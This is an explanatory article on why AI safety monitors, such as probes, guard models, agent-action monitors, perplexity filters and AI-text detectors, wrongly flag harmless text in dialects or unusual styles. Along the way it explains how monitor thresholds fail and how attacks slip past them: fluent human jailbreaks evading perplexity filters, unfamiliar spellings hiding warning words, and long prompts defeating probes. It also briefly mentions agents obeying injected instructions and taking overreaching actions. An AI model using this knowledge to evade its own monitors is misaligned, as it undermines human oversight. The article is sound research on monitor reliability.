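# How unusual writing style affects false positives in AI monitors

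## Monitors, false positives and unfamiliar writing

A monitor is an automated system that scores text or model activity and flags what looks harmful or forbidden. Companies that run AI systems use monitors to block requests for help with cyberattacks, to screen replies before a user sees them, and to hold back dangerous commands from AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Sometimes a monitor flags a harmless item. This error, called a false positive, leaves someone with a refused answer, a stalled task or an accusation. Most monitors learn from examples that are mainly in edited standard English. The question is whether they flag harmless text more often when its style differs from those examples, as it often does in dialect, translated text and terse notes.

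Here is one request in three styles:

- Standard English: "My laptop keeps freezing. How do I kill the program that is causing it?"
- African American English, with the "be" that marks a repeated event: "My laptop be freezing. How I kill the program that's causing it?"
- Clipped notes: "laptop freezing repeatedly. kill program causing it, how"

All three writers want the same harmless help, so a monitor for harm should pass all three. The scores for their messages may differ a little, but the difference affects a writer only if their message crosses the threshold at which the monitor acts.

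In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) gave NSFW-T, a filter for image prompts, two descriptions of the same black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The filter flags anything that scores above 0.5. It scored the standard English description at 0.07 and the African American English one, which has "sittin'" and "da window" in it, at 0.69. Kim and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such jumps occur.

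### Kinds of monitor and where they sit

Keyword rules are the simplest kind of monitor. An engineer lists words or patterns, and the program flags any text that contains one. Rules take very little compute and usually run at the gateway, before a request reaches the AI model. A rule against "kill" would flag all three laptop requests, so it would at least treat them equally, but it would also miss any threat that doesn't use the word.

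A trained text classifier, such as NSFW-T, learns from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and gives each new text a score. Such classifiers can screen requests at the gateway, replies on the way out, or both. Their position affects how serious a mistake is. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that a user can sometimes get past a language model's own refusal by rephrasing, while a gateway block is final for that input because the model never receives it.

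Guard models, which are used in the same places, are language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. They can use context that a word list ignores. Some, such as the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), classify messages under a written policy that the developer supplies. A common test for guard models uses harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in that test.

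An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the AI model serving the user. Activations are a long list of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a request. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, adds up the results and averages over the tokens. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this is less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need for the same job.

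A language-model monitor, one of the more expensive kinds, is a general language model instructed to read another model's requests, reasoning or actions and rate how suspicious they are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules first let through safe operations, such as reading a file. For the rest, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the monitor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, so many people now work under this kind of monitor.

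Services often run monitors in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system with a linear probe as its first stage and a larger ensemble as its second. Which mistakes reach the user depends on which cases the second stage reviews. In Anthropic's coding agent, the second stage rereads everything the first has flagged and can clear it. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, the language model receives only the cases that the probe classifies with low confidence, and the probe's decision is final for the rest. If that probe confidently flags harmless text because of its dialect, the language model never reviews the mistake.

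### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all these monitors produce a score, a number that rises with suspicion. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores above it. Take an invented monitor that has read 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

| Score | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 36 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 855 |
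| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Recall, the share of harmful messages it flags, is 80%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless messages it flags, is 5%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on both the monitor and the share of messages that are harmful, and it drops steeply when that share is below one in ten.

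Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the FPR to 1% and lifts precision to 87%, but recall falls to 60%. Real systems face the same tradeoff. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor, which was instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. A careful second reading cut this to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that the monitor missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52.

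Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the AUC (area under the curve, also AUROC). This is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If the three bands of the table are the only scores, a harmful message scores higher than a harmless one in 78.4% of pairs and ties in 20.4%, so the AUC is 0.784 + 0.102, or about 0.89. But *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that operators have to run a monitor at a particular threshold. One of Gao's probes, which monitored an agent that might obey malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms.

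Calibrating a monitor means choosing a threshold on sample text so that the error rate meets a target. (Other writers use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.) The sample has to be large enough. Suppose the operator wants an FPR of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless samples. The threshold will be too low if all *m* samples score below the true 5% cut-off, which happens with probability 0.95 to the power *m*. This probability is below 5% only if *m* is at least 59, the minimum that Gao gives. Keeping it below 5% for a target FPR of 1% requires 299 samples.

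The sample must also resemble the text the monitor will read. In the agent tests, thresholds that Gao had set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks, counted per task over ten attempts. A threshold can also meet its target on average while far exceeding it for one group. Suppose 100 of the 900 harmless messages in the table are in dialect, and 20 of the 45 false positives are among them. The overall FPR is 5%, but it is 20% for the dialect writers and about 3% for everyone else. To have Gao's assurance for every dialect, an operator would need a large enough sample of harmless messages from each.

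### Style, content and distance

Everything so far assumes that we can separate how a text is written from what it asks for. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish "semantic" features, which are associated with the label a classifier must predict, from "background" features, which are independent of it. For a monitor, content is then whatever bears on harm, and style is whatever occurs equally in harmful and harmless text. These definitions depend on how features actually relate to harm, not on what a monitor has learned, so a monitor may still treat a dialect as a sign of harm when the dialect has no bearing on it.

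Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) warn in *STEB*, a benchmark for measures of style, that style and meaning are hard to separate and may overlap. For example, the clipped version of the laptop request leaves out the word "my", and whose laptop it is could reasonably affect whether a monitor for computer intrusion flags the request.

The training distribution is the mix of texts a monitor learned from. Distribution shift is any difference between those texts and the ones it is used on. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI agents, gives an example. A classifier had learned from prose examples to detect prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions into a model. When applied to an agent's actions, it blocked 14 of 50 ordinary ones, such as writing a file or sending an email. It gave each of the 14 a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold would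 not have helped.

Prompt length can also cause both false positives and missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. One design flagged 1.1% of harmless short prompts and 82% of harmless long ones. Another flagged none of the harmless long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

To study style in particular, one needs some measure of stylistic distance, that is, of how far the form of a text lies from the training distribution. Perplexity is the most common. It measures how surprising a text is to a given language model, and it is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

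perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) )

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693. Their average is 1.213, and exp(1.213) is about 3.4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, and it varies with genre as well as with skill or dialect. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran one model over several kinds of Czech text by human writers. The natural log of perplexity averaged 2.40 for Wikipedia articles and 3.19 for schoolchildren's essays, which correspond to perplexities of about 11 and 24. Perplexity is also only a proxy for how unfamiliar a text is to the monitor, unless the model used to measure it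 learned from the same text as the monitor. Repetition lowers perplexity whatever the style.

Another measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and form. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so texts whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction are close. Kim and colleagues added typing errors to standard English until its embedding was as far from the original's as the dialect version's was. The choice of embedding matters a lot, because most are designed to capture meaning rather than style. On the style tasks of Rivera Soto and colleagues, a leading general-purpose embedding scored 34.7, a simple count of function words such as "the" and "you" scored 36.5, and the best style embedding scored 50.8.

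One can also train a classifier to tell two corpora apart, such as the monitor's training text and a month of real requests. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between them. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika et al., 2020) lists this among a dozen measures under the name Proxy-A-Distance. The usual formula is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate, so the distance runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. The classifier can use any difference, including topic, so the distance measures style only if the two corpora match in content.

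None of these distances measures error. Arora and colleagues used reviews of local businesses to test a classifier trained on film reviews. Perplexity separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly (AUC 0.987), yet the classifier was as accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) as on the film reviews (93.8%). For a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity detected a change of corpus slightly less well (0.946), but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Unfamiliar text is therefore a reason to test a monitor, but only testing can show whether its error rates have changed.

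### Evidence from AI-text detectors and content moderation

Much of that testing concerns two types of system that are similar to the monitors in AI services but older. AI-text detectors judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and content moderation systems look for abuse in online posts. Both score text against a threshold, and both have been used on writing from large and varied groups of people. False positives are unusually easy to establish for detectors. If a student wrote an essay before ChatGPT existed, a detector that attributes it to a chatbot is wrong. False positives in moderation are harder to establish because people can disagree about whether a comment is offensive.

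The analogy to monitors is weaker for detectors than for moderation. A detector tries to identify authorship, and one that relies on perplexity treats predictable text as suspect, which puts plain and careful prose at risk. A monitor for harm has no such reason to distrust predictable text, and an unusual style might raise its score rather than lower it. Findings about detectors therefore show that style can produce uneven error rates, but the direction and size of the effect need not carry over to monitors. Moderation is closer because it also targets a kind of harm. Even so, an insult in a public comment differs from a request for attack code or an agent's command to delete a server, and much of what the newer monitors read is written by machines.

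The consequences of errors also differ, and they influence where thresholds are set. A false positive from a detector can lead to an accusation of cheating. In Anthropic's coding agent, it usually leads to one retry, in which the agent tries another approach. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for probes on Gemini, they weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. One system's FPR is therefore a poor predictor of the FPR of a system with different priorities.

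The tools also change or are retired. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, was for years the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Its operators updated it without version numbers, so nobody can rerun many published results on the model that produced them. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026. Detectors have changed too, and Al Ali and colleagues found that current ones for Czech do not rely on perplexity.

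*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the evidence of wrongly flagged dialect in moderation research comes mostly from varieties of English, while the evidence of missed harm comes mostly from languages with little training data. The claim that the same writers suffer both errors is therefore largely an inference. The paper tested five open systems in eleven languages and found both errors together for one language in one system.

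## Why unfamiliar style might raise or lower a monitor's score

A monitor that had learned exactly how text relates to harm would ignore style. This follows from the definition in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, under which style is whatever occurs equally in harmful and harmless text. If style and content also vary independently, the odds that a text is harmful are the product of three terms:

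odds of harm = prior odds × p(content | harmful) / p(content | harmless) × p(style | harmful) / p(style | harmless)

The last ratio is 1 by definition, so it drops out. Arora and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data that had 200 numerical features. The best possible linear classifier gave every style feature a weight of zero, so moving the data any distance along those features did not change the classifier's scores.

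Classifiers trained on real text did not match this ideal. Arora and colleagues found the loss of accuracy described earlier, but in three of their twelve pairs of corpora, accuracy rose on the unfamiliar text, by up to 6.9 points. Low confidence was also a poor sign that text was unfamiliar, and perplexity detected unfamiliar text better in eleven of the twelve pairs.

There are at least five ways for a real monitor to fall short of the ideal, and they call for different repairs.

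### Perplexity rules that work in opposite directions

Some monitors respond to style because their score is the text's perplexity. AI-text detectors of this kind flag text for being too predictable, while filters for machine-made gibberish flag it for being too surprising.

Detectors have a sound basis for treating low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) measured perplexity with five small language models and found that the median for model-written text was 0.24 to 0.45 times the median for human text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains why this rule also flags careful human prose. A good test would divide the probability that a machine would write the text by the probability that a person would. A perplexity score alone approximates the first probability and ignores the second. A polished formal essay is likely to come from either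 a machine or a person, so it is weak evidence of machine authorship, but its low perplexity makes it look like strong evidence.

In Smirnov's tests, a bare likelihood score rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one in 67.5% of pairs. A related score, based on the rank of each actual word among the model's predictions, did so in 90.7%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare a text's perplexity with a baseline for that same text, did so in only 45.4% and 32.8%, so the penalty on formal writing comes from the missing baseline.

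Smirnov also found that lightly correcting the grammar in essays by non-native writers raised a trained detector's score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while edits to clean journalism barely changed it. Heavily corrupting a text, however, made the detector flag it as machine-written again. So a few mistakes may keep such a detector from flagging a writer's text, but many mistakes may not.

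Gibberish filters were a response to an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2023, in which a program searches for a string of about 20 tokens that makes a chatbot comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The strings usually look like nonsense. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds the highest value among a set of plainly worded harmful requests. A second version checked ten tokens at a time, so that a long ordinary prompt couldn't dilute a short burst of nonsense. At most 1% of the attack prompts got past either version.

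The two versions of the filter flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of harmless instructions from a standard test set. The plain version's rate ranged from 2.7% to 11.1% on the same prompts, depending on which of five models supplied the perplexities. The plainly worded harmful requests all passed, because Jain and colleagues had set the threshold to let them through. A filter like this detects one kind of attack, and a flag gives little information about whether the request itself is harmful.

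In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts and see which ones score high. Nearly 90% of the attack strings had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with misspelt English, words from other languages, code, mathematics or odd symbols. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's model from instructions hidden in emails, similarly warns that a single threshold may not fit prompts with code, web addresses or mathematics.

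Attack prompts are long, while strange but harmless prompts are mostly short, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. This raised the F2 score, an accuracy measure that favours recall over precision, from 87% to 94%. The classifier still missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which read like normal English. A long, harmless message in an unfamiliar dialect might resemble an attack in both perplexity and length.

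A newer filter should raise fewer false alarms over occasional mistakes. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tracks the model's uncertainty token by token and keeps a running sum that resets after an isolated spike, so only a sustained rise triggers the alarm. One misspelt word would usually cause a spike, but a whole message in a dialect that the model predicts poorly could cause a sustained rise, so the filter would need separate testing on dialect.

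Al Ali and colleagues point out that a limited vocabulary lowers perplexity and grammar errors raise it, so the same writer could be flagged by a rule against low perplexity or a rule against high perplexity. In English, the TOEFL essays behind the best-known finding of detector bias had a typical perplexity of about 12, compared with 20 for essays by American schoolchildren. In Czech, non-native writers had the higher perplexity, at about 32 compared with 24 for native schoolchildren. Czech has more complex word endings, and Al Ali and colleagues found that errors had a larger effect than limited vocabulary there. A detector that only checks for low perplexity would therefore tend to flag the learners of English, while a gibberish filter, which checks for high perplexity, would tend to flag the learners of Czech.

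Most harm monitors don't apply a threshold to perplexity. If they respond to style, the cause is their training data, labels or thresholds.

### Shortcut features

The style ratio in the formula is 1 in the world at large, but it can differ in the training data. Suppose that 30% of the harmful training texts contain a dropped "g", as in "sittin'", but only 3% of the harmless ones do, perhaps because the harmful texts came from social media and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia. A classifier will then learn to treat the spelling as evidence of harm. The spelling will multiply the odds of harm by 30/3 = 10, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the log odds.

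Take a harmless message to which the classifier would give a 5% chance of harm before considering the spelling:

- No marker considered: odds 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, probability 5%
- One marker: odds 0.53, probability 34%
- A second, independent marker of the same strength: odds 5.3, probability 84%

With a threshold of 0.5, the message with one marker passes and the message with two does not. Nothing about the request has changed.

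The 84% figure assumes that the two markers are independent, but dialect features tend to occur together. If two markers always occurred in the same texts, the second would add no information and the correct figure would stay at 34%. A naive Bayes classifier would still give 84%, because it multiplies the ratios as if the markers were independent. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly, so it would divide the weight of 2.3 between the two markers. How heavily a classifier penalises a thick dialect compared with a light one therefore depends partly on the learning method.

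A detector can learn to use text length as a shortcut. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained AI-text detectors on Kazakh. In the training data, 18.5% of machine-written texts were under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human-written ones. One detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. Adding training text from two Kazakh-built models, one of which usually wrote under 120 words, raised the false positive rate on the short excerpts to 82.2%. In another version of the detector, matching the lengths of human and machine training texts lowered that rate from 26.9% to 13.2%. This is good evidence that the detector had learned to treat short length as a sign of machine authorship, though about half of the error remained after length matching.

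Errors caused by shortcuts also tend to be confident. Arora and colleagues tested a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Word overlap had been a useful clue in training, but the test pairs shared most of their words even though the second sentence did not follow from the first. The classifier's confidence barely distinguished these pairs from ordinary ones (AUC 0.55), while perplexity distinguished them almost perfectly (AUC 0.98).

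If shortcuts are the cause, the effect should depend on the particular feature, not on how unfamiliar the text is overall. Results for NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter, fit this. Kim and colleagues found that its false positive rate rose by 28.2 points for Chicano English and 16.8 for African American English, hardly changed for Indian English, and fell by 7.5 for Jamaican English. Typos that moved the embedding equally far made almost no difference.

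Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier of the same design on standard English alone, so no dialect marker could have been associated with harm in that training set. Its FPR on dialect still differed from its FPR on standard English by 11.5 points on average, mostly because it flagged more of the harmless dialect prompts. The classifier might have learned to associate dialect with harm during pre-training, when a language model learns from large amounts of general text, or the dialect prompts might share some other feature with the harmful ones. In the paper's printed examples, the harmless standard prompts are strings of fragments separated by commas, the harmful ones read more like sentences, and translation into dialect makes some of the fragments more like sentences. These few examples can't settle the cause, but they show that a "dialect" effect may be due to a feature that isn't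 specific to any dialect.

### Labels that carry annotators' misreadings

The cases so far involved correct labels and a lopsided sample, but labels can also be wrong. Annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake friendly teasing for abuse, a possibility that annotation studies of African American English have investigated. If they do, the dialect predicts the label, so it no longer counts as style under Arora and colleagues' definition, and the classifier that best predicts those labels will use the dialect.

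Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments written in a dialect are abusive. The annotators catch all 50, but they also misread 95 of the other 950 as abusive. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will flag 145 comments. Its false positive rate is zero when measured against those labels but 10% when measured against what the writers meant. Only about a third of the comments it flags are abusive.

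This makes biased labels difficult to discover. The classifier will still score well on a larger test set labeled by the same annotators, and it will learn their misreading more precisely if they label more training data. Finding the error requires labels from another source, such as annotators who speak the dialect. Paired experiments can avoid this problem by giving the dialect version of a text the same label as the standard version. For the same reason, annotators' misreadings of dialect cannot explain the 11.5-point gap in the classifier that Kim and colleagues trained, although annotators might still have influenced an older filter such as NSFW-T.

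The labels for AI-text detectors are more reliable, but not entirely so. Ozaman, a native speaker of Kazakh, checked 52 of the passages in the "human" class and found only 33 valid. Most of the other 19 were broken or truncated, and five read like machine translation.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

A monitor can be good at telling harmful from harmless text in a new style and still flag far too much of it. This can happen if text in that style generally scores higher than the text the operator used to choose the threshold. If it generally scores lower, the monitor may flag too little.

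If the scores of harmless text follow a normal distribution, an operator who wants an FPR of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If harmless text in a new style scores one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the FPR for that style is 9.2%. In the table, harmful texts score three standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones, and the change in style shifts both groups equally.

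| Shift in scores, in standard deviations | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Down 1 | 0.04% | 37% |
| None | 1.0% | 75% |
| Up 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Up 1 | 9.2% | 95% |

The AUC within the style is 0.98 in every row, so a researcher who reported only the AUC would miss the problem. The FPR grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. The same upward shift of one standard deviation multiplies an FPR of 5% by about five, to 26%, and an FPR of 0.1% by about eighteen, to 1.8%. A wider spread of scores also raises the FPR, from 1% to 6% if the standard deviation grows by half while the mean stays the same.

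Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, but the approximation can be useful. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that changes in the mean and spread of scores accounted for most changes in the FPR of probes after model updates.

Ozaman's detector for machine-written Kazakh text, for example, ranked machine text above human text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, yet it flagged 7.6% of human passages at the default threshold of 0.5. Ozaman concludes that the ranking transfers to unseen human writing but the threshold does not. Resetting the threshold on 391 human passages that were not used in training lowered the FPR to 0.8%, and the detector still caught 98.8% of text from models in its training data. For unfamiliar models, however, recall fell from 94.8% to 83.5%.

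Recalibration cannot help when the monitor's score ranks texts poorly. Ozaman also tested five public detectors trained on English, whose AUCs on Kazakh ranged from 0.29 to 0.65. With their thresholds reset for a 1% FPR, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. Recalibrating a monitor therefore helps show why it fails. The threshold was the main problem if a new one makes both error rates tolerable, but if the new threshold restores the FPR only by letting nearly everything through, the monitor never had a usable score for that kind of text.

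In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on nine kinds of text and tested it on a tenth, repeating this so that each of the ten was left out once. The AUC averaged 0.934, yet 60.4% of 5,000 human texts received a score of at least 0.95, nominally near-certainty that a machine had written them. When the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on each new kind of text, the detector caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts. The kinds of text differed in topic and source as well as style, so the size of the effect may not carry over to dialect.

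If dialect writers' harmless messages consistently score higher than other writers', raising a shared threshold lowers both groups' FPRs but leaves dialect writers with the higher one. In Smirnov's tests, calibrating a detector for formal student essays cut the share of essays it flagged from 68% to 42%, but stronger supervision of this kind could raise the rate for another population to as much as 80%. Separate thresholds avoid this problem if the operator can reliably identify the style.

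### Unfamiliar features with no learned weight

All the mechanisms so far can raise the score of harmless text. An unfamiliar style can also hide the features that a monitor relies on.

A simple word-based classifier starts from a base score and adds a learned weight for each word that occurred in its training data. Other words add nothing. Suppose the base score is −3 in log odds and a threat contains two warning words with weights of 2.5 and 2. The total is 1.5, a probability of 82%, so the classifier flags the threat at a threshold of 50%. If the writer spells the second word in a way that never occurred in training, the total falls to −0.5, or 38%, and the classifier misses the threat. A harmless message with no warning words stays at −3, or about 5%, however its writer spells it. A harmless message that would have been wrongly flagged, such as one about killing a frozen program, may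 pass if its warning word has an unfamiliar spelling. Unfamiliar spelling therefore increases misses, while false positives stay the same or fall.

OpenAI's moderation service behaved roughly like this in tests by Kim and colleagues. It caught 30.0% of harmful image prompts in standard English, 3.1 points fewer in African American English and 4.6 points fewer in Jamaican English. Its FPR stayed near 0.2% throughout, so it had almost no room to fall. NSFW-T's results for Jamaican English fit less well. Its FPR fell by 7.5 points, as expected if weights were missing, but its recall rose by 1.6 points, so there must have been another cause too.

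The share of unknown words is, on its own, a poor predictor of false positives. Al Ali and colleagues trained a word-based detector of AI text on Czech. It wrongly flagged 8.7% of essays by non-native writers, in which 22.2% of the words were new to it, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts, in which only 17.0% were new. The false positives on the abstracts must have come from words the detector already knew.

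Modern classifiers can get some information from almost any word, because they break unfamiliar spellings into known pieces and most begin as language models whose pre-training text included a good deal of dialect. Smirnov found that a simple classifier built on an AI-text detector's pre-trained network, before that network was trained for detection, achieved 76% of the full detector's above-chance ability to recognise text from new generators. In such a network, an unfamiliar feature may have a weight that nobody chose, which could raise or lower the score.

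### What each mechanism predicts

These mechanisms can operate together, and their effects on a single filter may partly cancel out. Experiments can still tell them apart because they would produce different results. The table compares them for random typing errors and for a dialect that is rare in the monitor's training data. "Recalibration" means setting a new threshold for that style, using text known to be harmless. "Balanced training data" means enough text in every style, with the same share of harmful text in each, labelled by the same sort of annotators as before.

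| Mechanism | Random typos | Dialect | Recalibration | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity rules | Fewer flags from a bare AI-text detector, more from a gibberish filter | The same, if the language model finds the dialect surprising; the reverse if it finds it predictable | Restores the FPR, but recall falls if the scores overlap | No direct effect, unless the language model that supplies the perplexities also learns from the new text |
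| Shortcut features | Little change, unless typos went with harm in training | More false positives for dialects whose markers went with harm; different effects for different dialects | Restores the average FPR, but writers who use more markers remain at greater risk | Removes the false association with the dialect |
| Misread labels | Little change | More false positives, which tests with the same labels cannot reveal | Restores the FPR only if the harmless sample has independent labels | No cure; more data teaches the misreading more precisely |
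| Thresholds that do not transfer | More or fewer flags, depending on how the scores move | The same, with harmful and harmless text still ranked well | Restores the FPR at little cost in recall | Helps only if it brings the styles' scores into line |
| No learned weight | More misses and no more false positives, if typos break up warning words | The same, if the dialect replaces warning words | A lower threshold recovers some of the missed harm | Gives the new features weights, so recall recovers |

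## Comparing groups of writers in detectors of AI-written text

The most direct way to look for uneven false positives is to collect texts by two groups of writers, run the same detector on both sets, and compare how often it wrongly flags them. A gap shows that the detector treats the two sets differently. Showing that style causes the gap is harder, because the groups' texts usually also differ in topic, length, and source.

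### The 2023 study of non-native English writers

The best-known comparison is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. The American essays came from a public dataset for automated essay scoring. The detectors, which included GPTZero, Originality.ai and one by OpenAI, were the versions available on 15 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

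On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, so Liang and colleagues suggested that the detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression. They also compared perplexity, but not false positives, in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference that had closed submissions two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had slightly lower perplexity, even after an adjustment for review scores.

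Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. They also asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Perplexity rose after the first change and fell after the second.

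These edits come closer to a test of style than the original comparison does, but ChatGPT chose the new words. A detector that flags a simplified American essay may be detecting ChatGPT's contribution, so the 56.7% flagged may not all be false positives. That doesn't explain the first result, in which ChatGPT's wording made the detectors flag fewer essays. Word choice clearly had a large effect on these detectors, but the experiment doesn't measure how large the effect is in purely human text. Word choice also affected how much machine writing they caught. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite its own college admission essays in literary language, the highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%.

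The comparison between the two groups has more serious problems. The American writers were about 13 or 14, while TOEFL takers are usually applying to universities. The groups also answered different questions, and their essays came from different kinds of source. Essays on an exam forum might follow memorised templates, for example, which would make them predictable whatever the writer's first language. Chance can't explain the 56-point gap, because the margin of error on a rate of 61% in 91 essays is about 10 points. But a small sample from one forum is a poor basis for a claim about non-native writers in general, and Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study. They also noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model.

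### Non-native writers of Czech

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, with more similar groups. They took 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years and matched each with an essay of similar length by a native schoolchild. Russian was the most common first language among the learners, at 27%, followed by Chinese at 16%. They also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

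As described earlier, the learners' essays had higher perplexity than the children's because grammar errors outweighed limited vocabulary. If the explanation from 2023 is right, detectors should therefore produce fewer false positives for the learners. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector: a simple word-based classifier, a fine-tuned Czech language model and a commercial product called Plagramme. The table shows the share of human texts each detector flagged. It also includes a second version of the language model, which they trained on text containing random characters and spaces. The last column covers thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

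| Detector | Learners | Native children | Proficient learners | Natives aged 16–18 | Thesis abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 47.6% | 28.4% | 89.7% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, trained with random noise | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% | 35.0% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

The apparent 19-point bias against learners in the second row came from a formatting difference in the children's essays. They contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are a different character to a computer. No other dataset in the study had them. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for the children rose from 28.4% to 57.6%, above the learners' 47.6%.

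Al Ali and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors was systematically biased against non-native writers. Genre mattered much more, as the word-based classifier's result for thesis abstracts shows. Plagramme flagged only 4% of the abstracts, so a better detector can avoid most of that problem.

Finding no systematic bias doesn't rule out a modest one, because the samples were small. Plagramme was tested on 100 essays from each of the two larger groups, and two flags in 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. Zero flags among 29 proficient learners is compatible with a rate as high as about 12%.

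Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That was better than the best 2023 detector, which flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but the gap between the two groups was still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with the essays' perplexity, so low perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap.

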